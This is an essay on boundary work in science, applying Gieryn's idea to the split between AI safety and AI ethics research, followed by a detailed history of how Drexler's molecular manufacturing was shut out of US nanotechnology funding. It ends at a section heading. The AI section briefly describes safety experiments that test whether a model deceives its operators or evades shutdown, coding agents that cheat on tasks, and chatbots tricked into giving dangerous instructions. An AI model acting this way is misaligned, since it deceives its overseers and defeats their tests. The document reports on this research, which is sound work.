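# How boundary drawing decides which AI risks count as legitimate research

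## What boundary work is and whom it divides in AI

Boundary work is the effort to present some activities as proper science and others as outside it, usually with money or authority at stake. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the concept in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). He defined it as scientists' attribution of selected characteristics to science (its practitioners, methods, stock of knowledge, values and organisation) to build a social boundary that marks some other intellectual activity as non-science. Science has many characteristics, some of which conflict, and a speaker who wants to keep a rival out will select the ones the rival lacks.

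In artificial intelligence (AI), the concept applies to a dispute among researchers over which of the technology's dangers deserve study. Some study whether AI systems could cause mass deaths or escape human control. Others study discrimination, surveillance and other harms from systems already in use. The two groups compete for some of the same grants, journal pages and meetings with officials, and people in each have described the other's subject as less than serious research.

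Such descriptions have practical consequences. Gieryn observed that school officials include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, and editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Courts and government hearings call recognised scientists as experts. Curriculum decisions also affect jobs, since universities have to hire people to teach the subjects they offer. When Gieryn wrote, taxpayers were providing about $1 billion a year for basic research at American universities. In this practical sense, legitimate research is research that funders, journals, employers and officials treat as deserving support and a hearing, whether or not its claims are true.

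### Tyndall, the phrenologists and the National Academy

John Tyndall (1820–1893), a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, wanted public money and university places for science when Britain offered little of either. The churches stood in his way because they had power over education and over how people explained natural events. The government still asked the Church of England for national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall backed an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran it. Engineers were also an obstacle, because self-taught men had built much of the industrial revolution and many Britons concluded that progress did not need scientific research.

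Tyndall described science differently to suit each opponent. He called it useful and empirical when arguing against religion, because it checked deductions against observed facts, but theoretical when distinguishing it from engineering, because it sought the unseen causes behind those facts. He said the brewer had learned "the conditions, not the reasons, of success". He also told audiences that science needed no practical justification, any more than Homer's *Iliad* did. Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often replied to requests for money that industrialists could pay for research if it was profitable. Science's value as culture gave the state a separate reason to pay.

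By 1914 British public spending on civil science had reached £2 million, or 3.6 percent of all civil expenditure. Gieryn thinks Tyndall's rhetoric helped, though he does not separate its effect from that of other changes in those decades. Tyndall did not always win. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866, but lost the argument to the engineers and resigned in protest in 1882.

In the Edinburgh case, the rival also claimed to be a scientist. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, each serving one mental faculty, and that the size of an organ shows the strength of its faculty. They believed an examiner could therefore read character from the bumps on a skull. Their leading advocate in the city, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. Anatomists at the medical school and their allies said that his religious and political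 ambitions spoiled his objectivity and that his theories were too vague to test. They also complained that he bypassed experts by appealing to the public. Combe answered that the experts had already declared their contempt and could not judge fairly, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

Some of this was a dispute about facts. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments on Combe's hypothesis that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. But the anatomists also largely succeeded in keeping phrenology out of scientific and educational institutions. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, the School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed the subject, and the British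 Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section. Physiologists meanwhile adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, but did not accept Combe as one of them.

In the third case, established scientists were protecting what they already had. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons, and in August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported the next month. To argue against controls, it separated the production of basic knowledge in universities from its use by companies and the military. It found that open scientific communication made up a very small part of the leakage, and blamed equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade for most of the rest. But the panel played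 down this separation when it argued for funding, telling legislators in the same report that America's technological lead depended on basic science and that federal funding of universities had levelled off about 15 years before.

Gieryn argued that science is both pure and applied, and that Tyndall and the panel exploited a real tension between the two. He did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. *Scientific Demarcation And Metascience* (2006), an essay on the rhetoric of science, is more critical, arguing that Tyndall's contrasts worked only because he hid that tension from his listeners. By its account, if he had admitted that science is both theoretical and applied, he could not have separated it cleanly from either theology or engineering.

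The essay also raises a concern about how audiences read definitions of science. In 1998 the National Academy published a booklet to help teachers defend evolution, which described scientific theories as so well supported that scientists no longer question them. String theory does not meet that standard, and neither did atomic theory in Ludwig Boltzmann's lifetime. Much of climate science also fails it, and the Academy was briefing policy makers on climate science three years later. The essay compares documents and does not measure what readers took from them, so harm from such a definition is plausible but not shown. The risk still matters to any field that studies events that have not happened yet, because a definition of science that excludes speculation excludes much of that field's work in advance.

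### The forms boundary work takes

Gieryn returned to the subject in a 1999 book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*. As Kasperowski, Hagen and Rohden (2021), in *Ethical Boundary Work in Citizen Science*, summarise it, the book names three strategies:

- Expulsion casts a rival who claims to be scientific out of science, with labels such as "pseudoscience" or "amateur". The Edinburgh anatomists did this to Combe.
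- Expansion extends scientists' authority into a domain that some other authority also claims, as Tyndall tried to do with the churches and the engineers.
- Protection of autonomy keeps outsiders from exploiting or directing science, and keeps the choice of problems and standards in scientists' hands. The National Academy panel is an example.

*Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004) describes researchers who used the label "science fiction" to mark Eric Drexler's molecular manufacturing as outside legitimate science. Drexler proposed using programmed machines to build products by positioning molecules.

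The attacks tend to draw on familiar norms. *Beyond regulatory compression*, an article on the regulation of health research, groups the attacks by what the critic questions: whether the finding contradicts current theory, whether others can replicate the procedure, or whether the researcher has financial or political motives. These are sensible questions, but the norms behind them are loose enough that a determined critic can usually find one that a rival breaks.

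Two extensions of the idea matter for AI. First, sociologists have applied it to ethics, where the line separates ethically acceptable research from unacceptable research. Kasperowski and colleagues cite work on stem-cell scientists and on animal experimenters, who were adept at drawing that line so that their own research counted as acceptable. A researcher can therefore lose standing because colleagues think the work is irresponsible, even if nobody calls it false. Second, Gieryn expected boundary-drawing rhetoric to appear between disciplines and specialties within science as well. Disputes in AI are usually of this kind, since the contending groups all include people with doctorates, university posts and publications.

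### The philosophers' question

Philosophers had long looked for a criterion that separates science from other activities and gives a reason to trust it more, which is known as the demarcation problem. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, under which a statement is scientific only if some conceivable observation would contradict it. Most people now working on the problem agree that falsifiability fails, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. One reason, which Larry Laudan gave in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), is that astrologers and flat-earthers count as scientific on Popper's criterion if they name some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds.

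Laudan thought the search for a criterion of science was misguided. A useful criterion would have to state both necessary conditions, to exclude creationism, and sufficient conditions, to establish that evolutionary biology is a science. It would also have to fit the cases that nearly everyone agrees on and identify something that makes scientific beliefs better grounded than others. Laudan found that each candidate he examined failed. Aristotle's criterion was certainty, which thinkers gave up in the nineteenth century once they accepted that any theory may need correction. Their successors turned to "the scientific method" but could not agree on what it was. Passing good tests doesn't distinguish science either, because carpenters have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, yet carpentry isn't a science, and parts of cosmology are scientific but highly speculative.

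He advised dropping words like "pseudo-science" and asking of any belief whether the evidence supports it. He also remarked that people typically use demarcation criteria as *machines de guerre* (engines of war) against their rivals, as Aristotle did against the Hippocratic doctors and Popper did against Marx and Freud. This remark is very close to what Gieryn was describing in the same year.

The term "boundary work" describes how people draw lines, whether or not they draw them in the right place. The Edinburgh anatomists were protecting their own positions when they rejected phrenology, but phrenology was still false. Evidence that a group had an interest in excluding someone is therefore not enough to show that the exclusion was a mistake.

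The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci argues against Laudan's verdict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025) defends the concept of pseudoscience by distinguishing it from ordinary error. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's femur for a mammal's will listen to colleagues and probably accept the correction, whereas a typical creationist has ready-made ways of avoiding the arguments that count. According to the entry, though, philosophers agree much more about particular cases than about general criteria.

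For AI, Laudan's advice to look at the evidence seems the better starting point, but it is hard to follow. Researchers disagree about what would count as evidence for claims about unprecedented catastrophes, so they return to the old argument about standards.

### A working test

Scientists often reject one another's claims, and most of this is ordinary criticism. Gieryn gave no procedure for telling such criticism apart from boundary work. The questions below are a rough test. They draw on the sociologists and philosophers above, but none of them proposed the questions in this form.

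1. Does the critic reject a specific claim, or a whole kind of work or person?
2. Does the critic hold insiders to the same standard of evidence?
3. Does a resource (a grant, a publication, a job, an invitation to advise) depend on the verdict?

The first question reflects a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between whole doctrines, such as homeopathy, and single claims, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The question also applies to people. According to *Scientific Demarcation And Metascience*, Einstein and Eddington suspected that religion had clouded the judgement of Georges Lemaître, the Catholic priest and physicist who proposed an early version of the big bang theory. Their suspicion was about Lemaître himself and did not make his equations less sound. The second question comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism, which holds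 that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed beforehand, regardless of who makes it. Gieryn himself emphasizes the third question.

Phrenology met both kinds of rejection. Hamilton's experiments on the cerebellum were criticism, because they challenged a specific claim with evidence. The refusal of lecture halls and of a section at the British Association targeted phrenology as a whole and denied its advocates a platform. Physiologists accepted some of Gall's ideas but still kept the phrenologists out.

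A yes to the test's third question proves little by itself, because grant panels and editors allocate something with every decision. The second question is the most informative and the hardest to answer, because it requires a comparison with how the same critic treats work from their own side, and critics rarely publish that comparison. A positive result also doesn't show that the critic has done anything wrong. Saying that an experiment on a language model lacked a control condition is criticism, while saying that people worried about human extinction should not sit on a grant panel is boundary work. The argument for excluding them would still have to be answered on its merits.

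### The communities in AI

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The most extreme catastrophic risks are called existential risks. Near-term harm is harm that current AI systems cause or could soon cause, such as discrimination, surveillance or dangerous advice.

Mainstream machine learning is the largest of the communities. Its members design and train systems that learn from data, and they commonly judge a method by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. They supply most of the reviewers for the big conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, and hold most posts in university departments and company laboratories. Many of them do no work on risk. They come closest in AI to the position of the Edinburgh anatomists, because researchers on risk of either kind often need their approval to publish or be hired.

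AI safety is the research community that works mainly on misalignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, although people dispute what else the name should cover. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Dangerous capabilities include helping people build weapons or break into computer networks. The community grew partly out of philosophical writing about machines more intelligent than people, which had little contact with laboratory work. Its members now run many experiments, such as putting a model in charge of a simulated company's email to see whether it deceives its operators or evades a shutdown.

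AI ethics is the research community that works mainly on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use. It draws on law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computer science. A typical study compares a face-recognition system's error rates across skin colours, or asks how a person can appeal when software has rejected their claim for a benefit. Some of this work is called "responsible AI", and its practitioners disagree about what counts as a proper evaluation, even though an outsider would put them in the same group. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, criticises benchmarks that treat a model as an isolated predictor and proposes to study how models, people and institutions shape one another's values.

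AI safety corresponds only roughly to the study of catastrophic risk, and AI ethics to the study of near-term harm. Safety researchers spend much of their time on systems that the public can use today, looking for ways to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions or for coding agents that cheat on their tasks. Ethics researchers also write about the future, for example about how automation will affect employment over decades or how much power a few companies may come to hold. Some problems, such as a model that deceives its users, belong to both fields. A critic who dismisses AI safety because forecasts of extinction are speculative therefore hasn't addressed its experiments on existing models. Dismissing AI ethics as short-sighted likewise overlooks its work on labour and power.

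## How molecular manufacturing was shut out of funded nanotechnology

In the late 1980s, American newspapers usually used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular manufacturing, Drexler's scheme for machines that position molecules. By 2003 the White House was asking Congress for $849 million a year for nanotechnology research, and the community around Drexler was receiving none of the money. In between, scientists had broadened the word's meaning, won a large government programme under that name, and then publicly distanced themselves from the people who had made it famous.

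In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) reconstructed these events from 1986 to 2005. In spring 2006 they interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists. They also read 52 issues of the newsletter of Drexler's Foresight Institute, 262 news and comment items from the journal *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings, and 327 newspaper and business stories. The interviewees were recalling events up to twenty years old, and the newsletter, a main source for the early period, came from one of the parties to the dispute. The *Science* items start in 1991 and the hearings in 1992, so the account is thinnest on what scientists thought in the 1980s and strongest after 2000.

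### Drexler's machines

Drexler was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s, with a strong interest in space colonies. He read molecular biology and noticed that living cells run on molecular machines, which biologists were learning to design. This led him, by the spring of 1977, to the idea of molecular machines that could build other molecular machines. Two years later he came across "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 after-dinner speech about manipulating matter on a very small scale.

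In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler compared the parts of cells with the parts of machines and presented Feynman's largely forgotten speech as the origin of the idea. Granqvist and Laurila think the speech gave him credibility partly because it was too vague for anyone to use against him.

The word "nanotechnology" reached the public with Drexler's 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer, had used it in 1974 for very precise machining. Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything from the atoms up, including copies of themselves. The copying was essential because one assembler would take far too long to make anything a person could use. If the machines kept doubling in number, one would become about a thousand after ten doublings and about a trillion after forty.

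Drexler thought the great benefits and the great danger of assemblers both came from their ability to copy themselves. He foresaw material abundance, the settlement of space, and machines that could extend life, perhaps indefinitely, by repairing cells. But if the copying ran out of control, the assemblers might consume the world's resources and leave a dead planet covered in "grey goo". He thought the technology was inevitable and that regulation might avert the worst outcomes.

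In the same year, Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to tell people about the possibilities and the dangers. It attracted mostly engineers. The wider scientific community was indifferent, and the few scientists who had heard of the idea considered it science fiction.

Officials were more receptive. In 1990 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment began a study of miniaturisation and invited fifteen people to a workshop, where Drexler was one of two who spoke for molecular approaches. In 1992 he testified at a congressional hearing on sustainable technologies chaired by Al Gore, and presented molecular manufacturing as a clean replacement for polluting factories. Both events took place several years before the scientists who later excluded him had a national programme.

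### A definition by size

A second meaning appeared within about a year of the book. In October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology projects and defined the subject as manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and most atoms are a few tenths of a nanometre across. The US government later defined it similarly, as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications".

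Drexler had defined nanotechnology by its goal, so research counted if it helped to reach that goal. The new definition was based on scale, so a chemist making catalyst particles, a physicist studying thin films and an engineer shrinking transistors could all qualify without changing what they did. Assemblers would have fallen within the size range too, but they lost their special claim to the name, and people could no longer presume that money for nanotechnology was money for assemblers.

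The breadth of the term "nanotechnology" helped with fundraising. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have something "so broad that failure is not an option". The term was less useful for describing anyone's work, and in the early 2000s most researchers working at the nanoscale still called themselves chemists, physicists or engineers.

In March 1990 the Foresight Institute used its newsletter to object to the "broader, British meaning" of nanotechnology, and its members began to say "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing" for Drexler's version. Peterson wrote in 1998 that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding" and that her side would probably have to keep moving to new terms.

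Meanwhile, scientists were setting up ordinary academic institutions for the subject. The journal *Nanotechnology* began in 1990 and *Nanostructured Materials* in 1992, both with academic editors. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, started a nanotechnology programme there in the early 1990s and shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, ball-shaped carbon molecules. He became the field's best-known spokesman and later Drexler's best-known critic. But he had given keynote talks at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997, and he later acknowledged that Drexler's ideas had drawn him into the subject.

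### Winning the National Nanotechnology Initiative

In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund American biomedical research, were on course to double their budget in five years, while support for physics, chemistry and engineering was flat. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology programme was one way to get elected officials excited about the physical sciences again.

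Officials from several federal science agencies began meeting regularly in November 1996 to compare their plans, and the group became a formal interagency body in September 1998. Its supporters began briefing the White House in 1999. In a January 2000 speech at the California Institute of Technology, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates federal spending on nanoscale research.

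The supporters borrowed heavily from the futurists' style. Smalley told a congressional hearing in June 1999 that "we are about to enter a golden new era" and that nanotechnology would revolutionise industry and people's lives. Clinton quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one. A pioneering physicist recalled in an interview that researchers seeking the money had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler". Both camps also claimed Feynman as their forerunner. An article in Caltech's magazine notes that the NNI's brochure invoked him, as Drexler did when he said the "revolutionary Feynman vision" had launched a global race.

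Smalley had already begun to draw a line by accepting the promise of a revolution but rejecting the self-replicating machines that Drexler thought would bring it about. Granqvist and Laurila cite his written testimony to the same 1999 hearing among their examples of scientists who dismissed the futurists' version with words such as "scary", "fantasy" and "a dream". Rosa Wang of the Foresight Institute later objected that people who deny molecular manufacturing to dismiss its dangers also deny the benefits the public has been led to expect. Her objection is fair for the grandest promises, but less fair for the many that never depended on assemblers, such as better computer chips.

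It is hard to say how much the visionary language helped win funding. The interviews show that scientists used it and that the budget imbalance gave them a reason to, but they can't show that Congress would have refused a plainer request.

Public funding grew tenfold between 2000 and 2005, and the money quickly changed the field. About a dozen American universities had nanotechnology centres in 2000. Within a few years, almost every major university with natural science departments had a centre or programme.

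### Grey goo becomes a liability

In April 2000, three months after Clinton's speech, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems who had spoken at Foresight events. Joy argued that nanotechnology and other new technologies threatened to wipe out humanity, and that research on them should stop. Newspapers around the world covered the essay. The Foresight Institute responded in June with guidelines for developing molecular nanotechnology safely, which scientists mostly ignored.

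In November, the *Science* article "Is Nanotechnology Dangerous?" reported that researchers had at first shrugged off such fears but were now arguing at meetings that the fears were implausible or wrong. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, said, "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe." Others could check the claim that grey goo was implausible, but Block was telling his colleagues to keep away from a group of people, which is expulsion in Gieryn's sense.

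More publicity followed. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of 1.58 million copies. *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 36 million, ran a related story on whether tiny machines could rule the world. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on technology, repeated the futurists' warnings in a report, and Prince Charles and others then voiced concern about grey goo.

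Public hostility had recently done great damage to genetically modified crops in Europe, and nanotechnology researchers feared the same treatment. They now had two reasons to reject assemblers. Many believed that chemistry ruled them out, as Smalley argued in a printed debate with Drexler in December 2003. They also thought they could lose their funding if they were associated with grey goo. A scientist could sincerely hold both views, and readers can rarely tell from the public statements which one led to the rejection.

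Scientists tried to turn attention to dangers they considered more plausible, above all the toxicity of very small particles. Legislators took up this concern in the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), a report accompanying a bill to put the NNI into law. It called possible effects on health and the environment "one of the more salient concerns" and explained that nanoparticles are small enough to enter living systems readily. Toxicity was a real question that laboratories could start studying at once. It also suited the programme, because toxicity is a problem of particular materials, which a manufacturer can test and replace.

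Policymakers were still listening to futurists at this point. On 9 April 2003 the committee took evidence on the social implications of nanotechnology from Peterson, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, a political scientist, and the chemist Vicki Colvin, who spoke about the health effects of nanoparticles. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), one piece of the testimony, warned that the subject might become the hardest issue facing policymakers in the coming decades. Granqvist and Laurila conclude from the transcript that long-term dangers dominated the session. The committee's own summary instead emphasizes public involvement and starting ethical research early, so that researchers can concentrate on "the most technically feasible scenarios", although nobody had yet officially established which scenarios those were.

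### The study that Congress changed

On 1 May 2003 the committee amended the bill, H.R. 766, to require two studies from the National Academy of Sciences. Representative Wu proposed one on whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible, and Representative Sherman proposed one on safety. Both amendments passed on a voice vote, so the report doesn't record who supported them. The committee rejected a proposal to reserve at least five percent of the money for research on social and ethical implications. The full House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH's summary of the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

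The Senate's version, S. 189, became law when the president signed it on 3 December. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. The table compares the committee's text of the House bill, printed the day before the vote as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), with the final law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

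| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of the feasibility study | "Study on Molecular Manufacturing" | "Study on Molecular Self-Assembly" |
| Question | Is it feasible to manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale? | Is molecular self-assembly a feasible way to manufacture them? |
| Detailed instructions | Examine the current technology, the main barriers and the relevant research; seek a consensus on feasibility; if feasible, estimate a date for commercial use and recommend a research agenda | None |
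| Subjects of the safety study | Seven, including self-replicating machines and the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development" | Six, including self-replicating machines; molecular manufacturing is gone |
| Timing | Feasibility within three years, safety within six | Both in the first outside review, due by June 2005 |

The central sentence on the feasibility study is almost the same in the Act as in the House's version. The main difference is that the Act has the words "molecular self-assembly for" before "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale". Whoever drafted the Act probably worked from the House's sentence.

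The inserted words changed the question. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into an ordered structure because of their shapes and the forces between them, as fatty molecules do when they form a cell membrane. Molecular manufacturing, as Drexler proposed it, instead depends on a machine to put molecules in place. A panel could therefore report that self-assembly works very well without assessing whether his proposal was feasible.

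Several commentators thought the new question was pointless. The science writer Philip Ball said the feasibility of self-assembly was beyond question. Paul Holister, who edited a nanotechnology newsletter, compared the study to an inquiry into whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. They were right that chemists already knew molecules assemble themselves, but it was still reasonable in 2003 to ask how far industry could use the process to make working devices.

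Drexler's supporters lost more from the change to the reviewers' instructions. Under the House bill, a finding that molecular manufacturing was feasible would have come with a date and a research agenda, which they could have taken to the funding agencies. A finding that it was not feasible would have carried the authority of the National Academy and done them serious harm. Either way, they would have had a ruling from a body outside the dispute. They got no such ruling because the final wording asked the reviewers how to handle self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, but not whether anyone could build them.

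The National Research Council's *Statement of Task*, which set the assignment for the Academy's reviewers, repeats the Act's self-assembly clause as Congress wrote it. The reviewers still examined molecular manufacturing in their 2006 report.

### Who changed the words

Suspicion fell on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association that had lobbied for the bill. The main evidence is in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Rawstern 2003), a collection of statements by people on several sides. Rocky Rawstern, who edited the website Nanotechnology Now, was campaigning to have the original study restored, so his selection is partisan. Most of the quotations are also second-hand, but some of the most useful come from the alliance itself.

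The alliance's newsletter noted with satisfaction that the bill, unlike earlier drafts, contained no elaborate study of "Drexler style molecular manufacturing". The journalist Howard Lovy gave a fuller account, based on what Nathan Tinker, the alliance's executive vice president, told him. In autumn 2003, Lovy reported, alliance leaders told Senator John McCain's staff that the section of the House bill on a feasibility study was troublesome. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with demonstrable market potential within about fifteen years. McCain chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which was responsible for S. 189.

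Mark Modzelewski, the alliance's executive director, told *U.S. News & World Report* that "the legitimate scientific community" and ultimately Congress had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He also ridiculed the theory that "some devious cabal" had pulled the research from the bill. The denial and Tinker's account could both be true if the alliance saw its actions as ordinary lobbying.

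The change could also have been a mistake or a compromise between the two chambers. Holister at first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers, and dropped that idea only after better-connected people told him the choice was deliberate. As for a compromise, the U.S. Senate's *S. 189*, as introduced, called for an outside review with ten tasks, none of which was a feasibility study. Senators may have accepted a weaker version of the House's study to settle the matter.

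There is good evidence that the alliance asked for the change, and the request likely mattered. But lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence, and the published statements don't identify who wrote the new phrase. They also don't show that McCain's staff acted on the request or that any scientist asked for the change. Peterson blamed "entrenched interests" without naming them.

The bill's sponsors had their own reason to avoid the subject. At a hearing in May, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 189, 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2006), Senator Ron Wyden complained that many Americans still thought nanotechnology was "the stuff of science fiction". He countered with examples of printers and inks that Oregon companies had already made. Yet the committee had not shut that side out entirely, since the witnesses that day included James Von Ehr,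 whose company Zyvex had ties to the Foresight Institute.

### What Foresight stopped saying

In December 2003, the month the president signed the Act, the NNI held a large workshop on nanotechnology's societal implications. The futurists, who had testified on the same subject in April, were absent. The workshop's report discussed the risks of nanomaterials, the social divisions that technology can create, and the need for multidisciplinary education, and it largely dismissed the futurists' concerns. Granqvist and Laurila don't say whether the futurists weren't invited or chose not to come. They also found no futurists in the later congressional hearings they studied.

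The Foresight Institute responded by changing its message, as it had done before. In the early 1990s it began to stress environmental benefits, and in 1999 its newsletter was encouraging members to avoid the word "nanotechnology" with researchers and officials. In January 2004 Peterson told readers that they "may notice a shift toward beneficial uses" of molecular nanotechnology. She and Drexler had concluded that they had to play down self-replication to be taken seriously. In October 2005 the organisation relaunched with a mission to ensure the "beneficial implementation of nanotechnology" and added near-term applications to its long-term interests.

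The people who had first warned the public about runaway self-replication were now saying less about it, though nothing in the account suggests they had come to think it safe. They wanted research money and a place in science policy, and the warning made both harder to get.

Scientists had more trouble with the public. Granqvist and Laurila's main finding is that a field that uses popular ideas to win support has difficulty drawing a boundary against them later. Novelists, journalists and campaigners kept using the futurist meaning, and scientists had no authority over them. Scientists also kept promising a revolution, which made them sound like the people they were disowning. Some chemists used "self-replication" as a technical term for something very different from Drexler's machines, a distinction few lay readers could follow.

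The evidence for this finding is stronger on the scientists' difficulties than on what the public believed, because Granqvist and Laurila measured news coverage and did not survey opinion. In their sample, popular culture and the futurists dominated coverage through most of the 1990s, but business and science dominated after 2000. That shift fits poorly with their conclusion that the futurist meaning persisted among the wider public. Their examples from 2003, including the reaction to *Prey* and Prince Charles's remarks, still show that scientists were failing to maintain the boundary in the years when they were working hardest to draw it.

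### Was the vision hijacked?

Drexler's supporters often describe these events as a theft. In their version, Feynman envisioned a radical technology, Drexler popularised it, and Congress funded it. Chemists and materials scientists then spent the money on stain-resistant trousers and mocked Drexler, whose ideas had won it for them. Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, gave a milder account on the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's speech. He wrote that members of Congress seemed to have Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in mind when they voted for the programme, and that no federal research money had gone to it since.

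Richard Jones, a British physicist, replied that this story is misleading at almost every point. In *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he argues that Feynman's speech was a set of loosely connected ideas about control on a small scale, not a single vision that someone could steal. Engineers had already realised some of those ideas without Drexler's help, in computer memory and in the layered materials used for lasers and light-emitting diodes.

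Jones also thinks the story gives Drexler too little credit. Drexler's early arguments drew on biology, which Feynman had barely touched, and he took the protein machines inside cells as his models. Jones's scientific disagreement with him is about what to learn from those machines, since physics in water at the nanoscale works very differently from the physics of cogs and gears. In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones says the idea of grey goo is probably wrong but that "radical nanotechnology" could still bring great benefits.

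The history of the word supports him. Taniguchi used it twelve years before *Engines of Creation*, and the British definition by size predates the NNI by more than a decade. The scientists who lobbied in the 1990s did not have to invent a new meaning to capture Drexler's money. Many were doing work that would have existed under another name.

Jones's objection has less force against the narrower complaint. Regardless of who had the better claim to the word "nanotechnology", scientists used visionary language to sell the programme and later treated the best-known visionaries as an embarrassment, and Congress dropped a study that might have settled whether those visionaries were right. Jones doesn't address the change in the Act. He and Keiper also disagree about funding, partly because they differ over what counts as funding for molecular manufacturing. Jones supposes that the NNI paid for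 some of the work on using microscope tips to carry out chemical reactions, which developed one of the ideas behind Drexler's proposal. Neither gives a count of grants. Keiper replied that he would still quibble about the NNI but that their views were otherwise similar.

Finally, Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, with China, Korea and Japan playing leading roles, and said that the American quarrel wasn't relevant elsewhere. If he is right, Washington's decisions can explain why American agencies did not fund molecular manufacturing, but not why laboratories in other countries also worked mostly on other things.

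## Whether molecular manufacturing deserved exclusion, and what it cost

Laboratories outside the United States may have passed over molecular manufacturing because their scientists did not think it would work. If they were right, American agencies lost little by refusing to fund it. Richard Smalley made the best-known case against it, first in a 2001 magazine article and then in an exchange of letters with Drexler published in 2003.

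### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and the chemist chooses ingredients, temperature and catalysts so that enough collisions give the right product. Drexler instead proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen site and press it there until a bond formed.

In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), Smalley asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never". The electrons that bond an atom in place respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby, so a machine that inserts one atom also disturbs its neighbours. Smalley concluded that the machine would need a separate arm for each of them. But the arms would not all fit, because they must be made of atoms and a reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre wide.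 He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that the arm's atoms would bond to the atom it was carrying, so the arm often could not release it in the right spot.

Finney (2001), quoting the article at length on an internet mailing list, remarked that none of this was new. Smalley had raised both problems in a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, after giving a keynote talk at a Foresight conference. He estimated that 10 or 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, which leaves up to 60 movements to control. But he said a robot finger with a catalyst or enzyme at its tip could probably do the job. His other doubt was about size, because if an assembler filled a cubic centimetre instead of a cubic micrometre, billions of them would not fit in a coffee cup, and making anything would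 take years.

By 2001 Smalley was calling the finger problems fundamental and unavoidable. Bill Joy's essay had appeared in the meantime, and the Foresight Institute later attributed Smalley's article to his fear for government funding. That fear did not rule out sincere doubts about the chemistry, and he returned to the enzyme in 2003.

### Enzymes, water and dry machines

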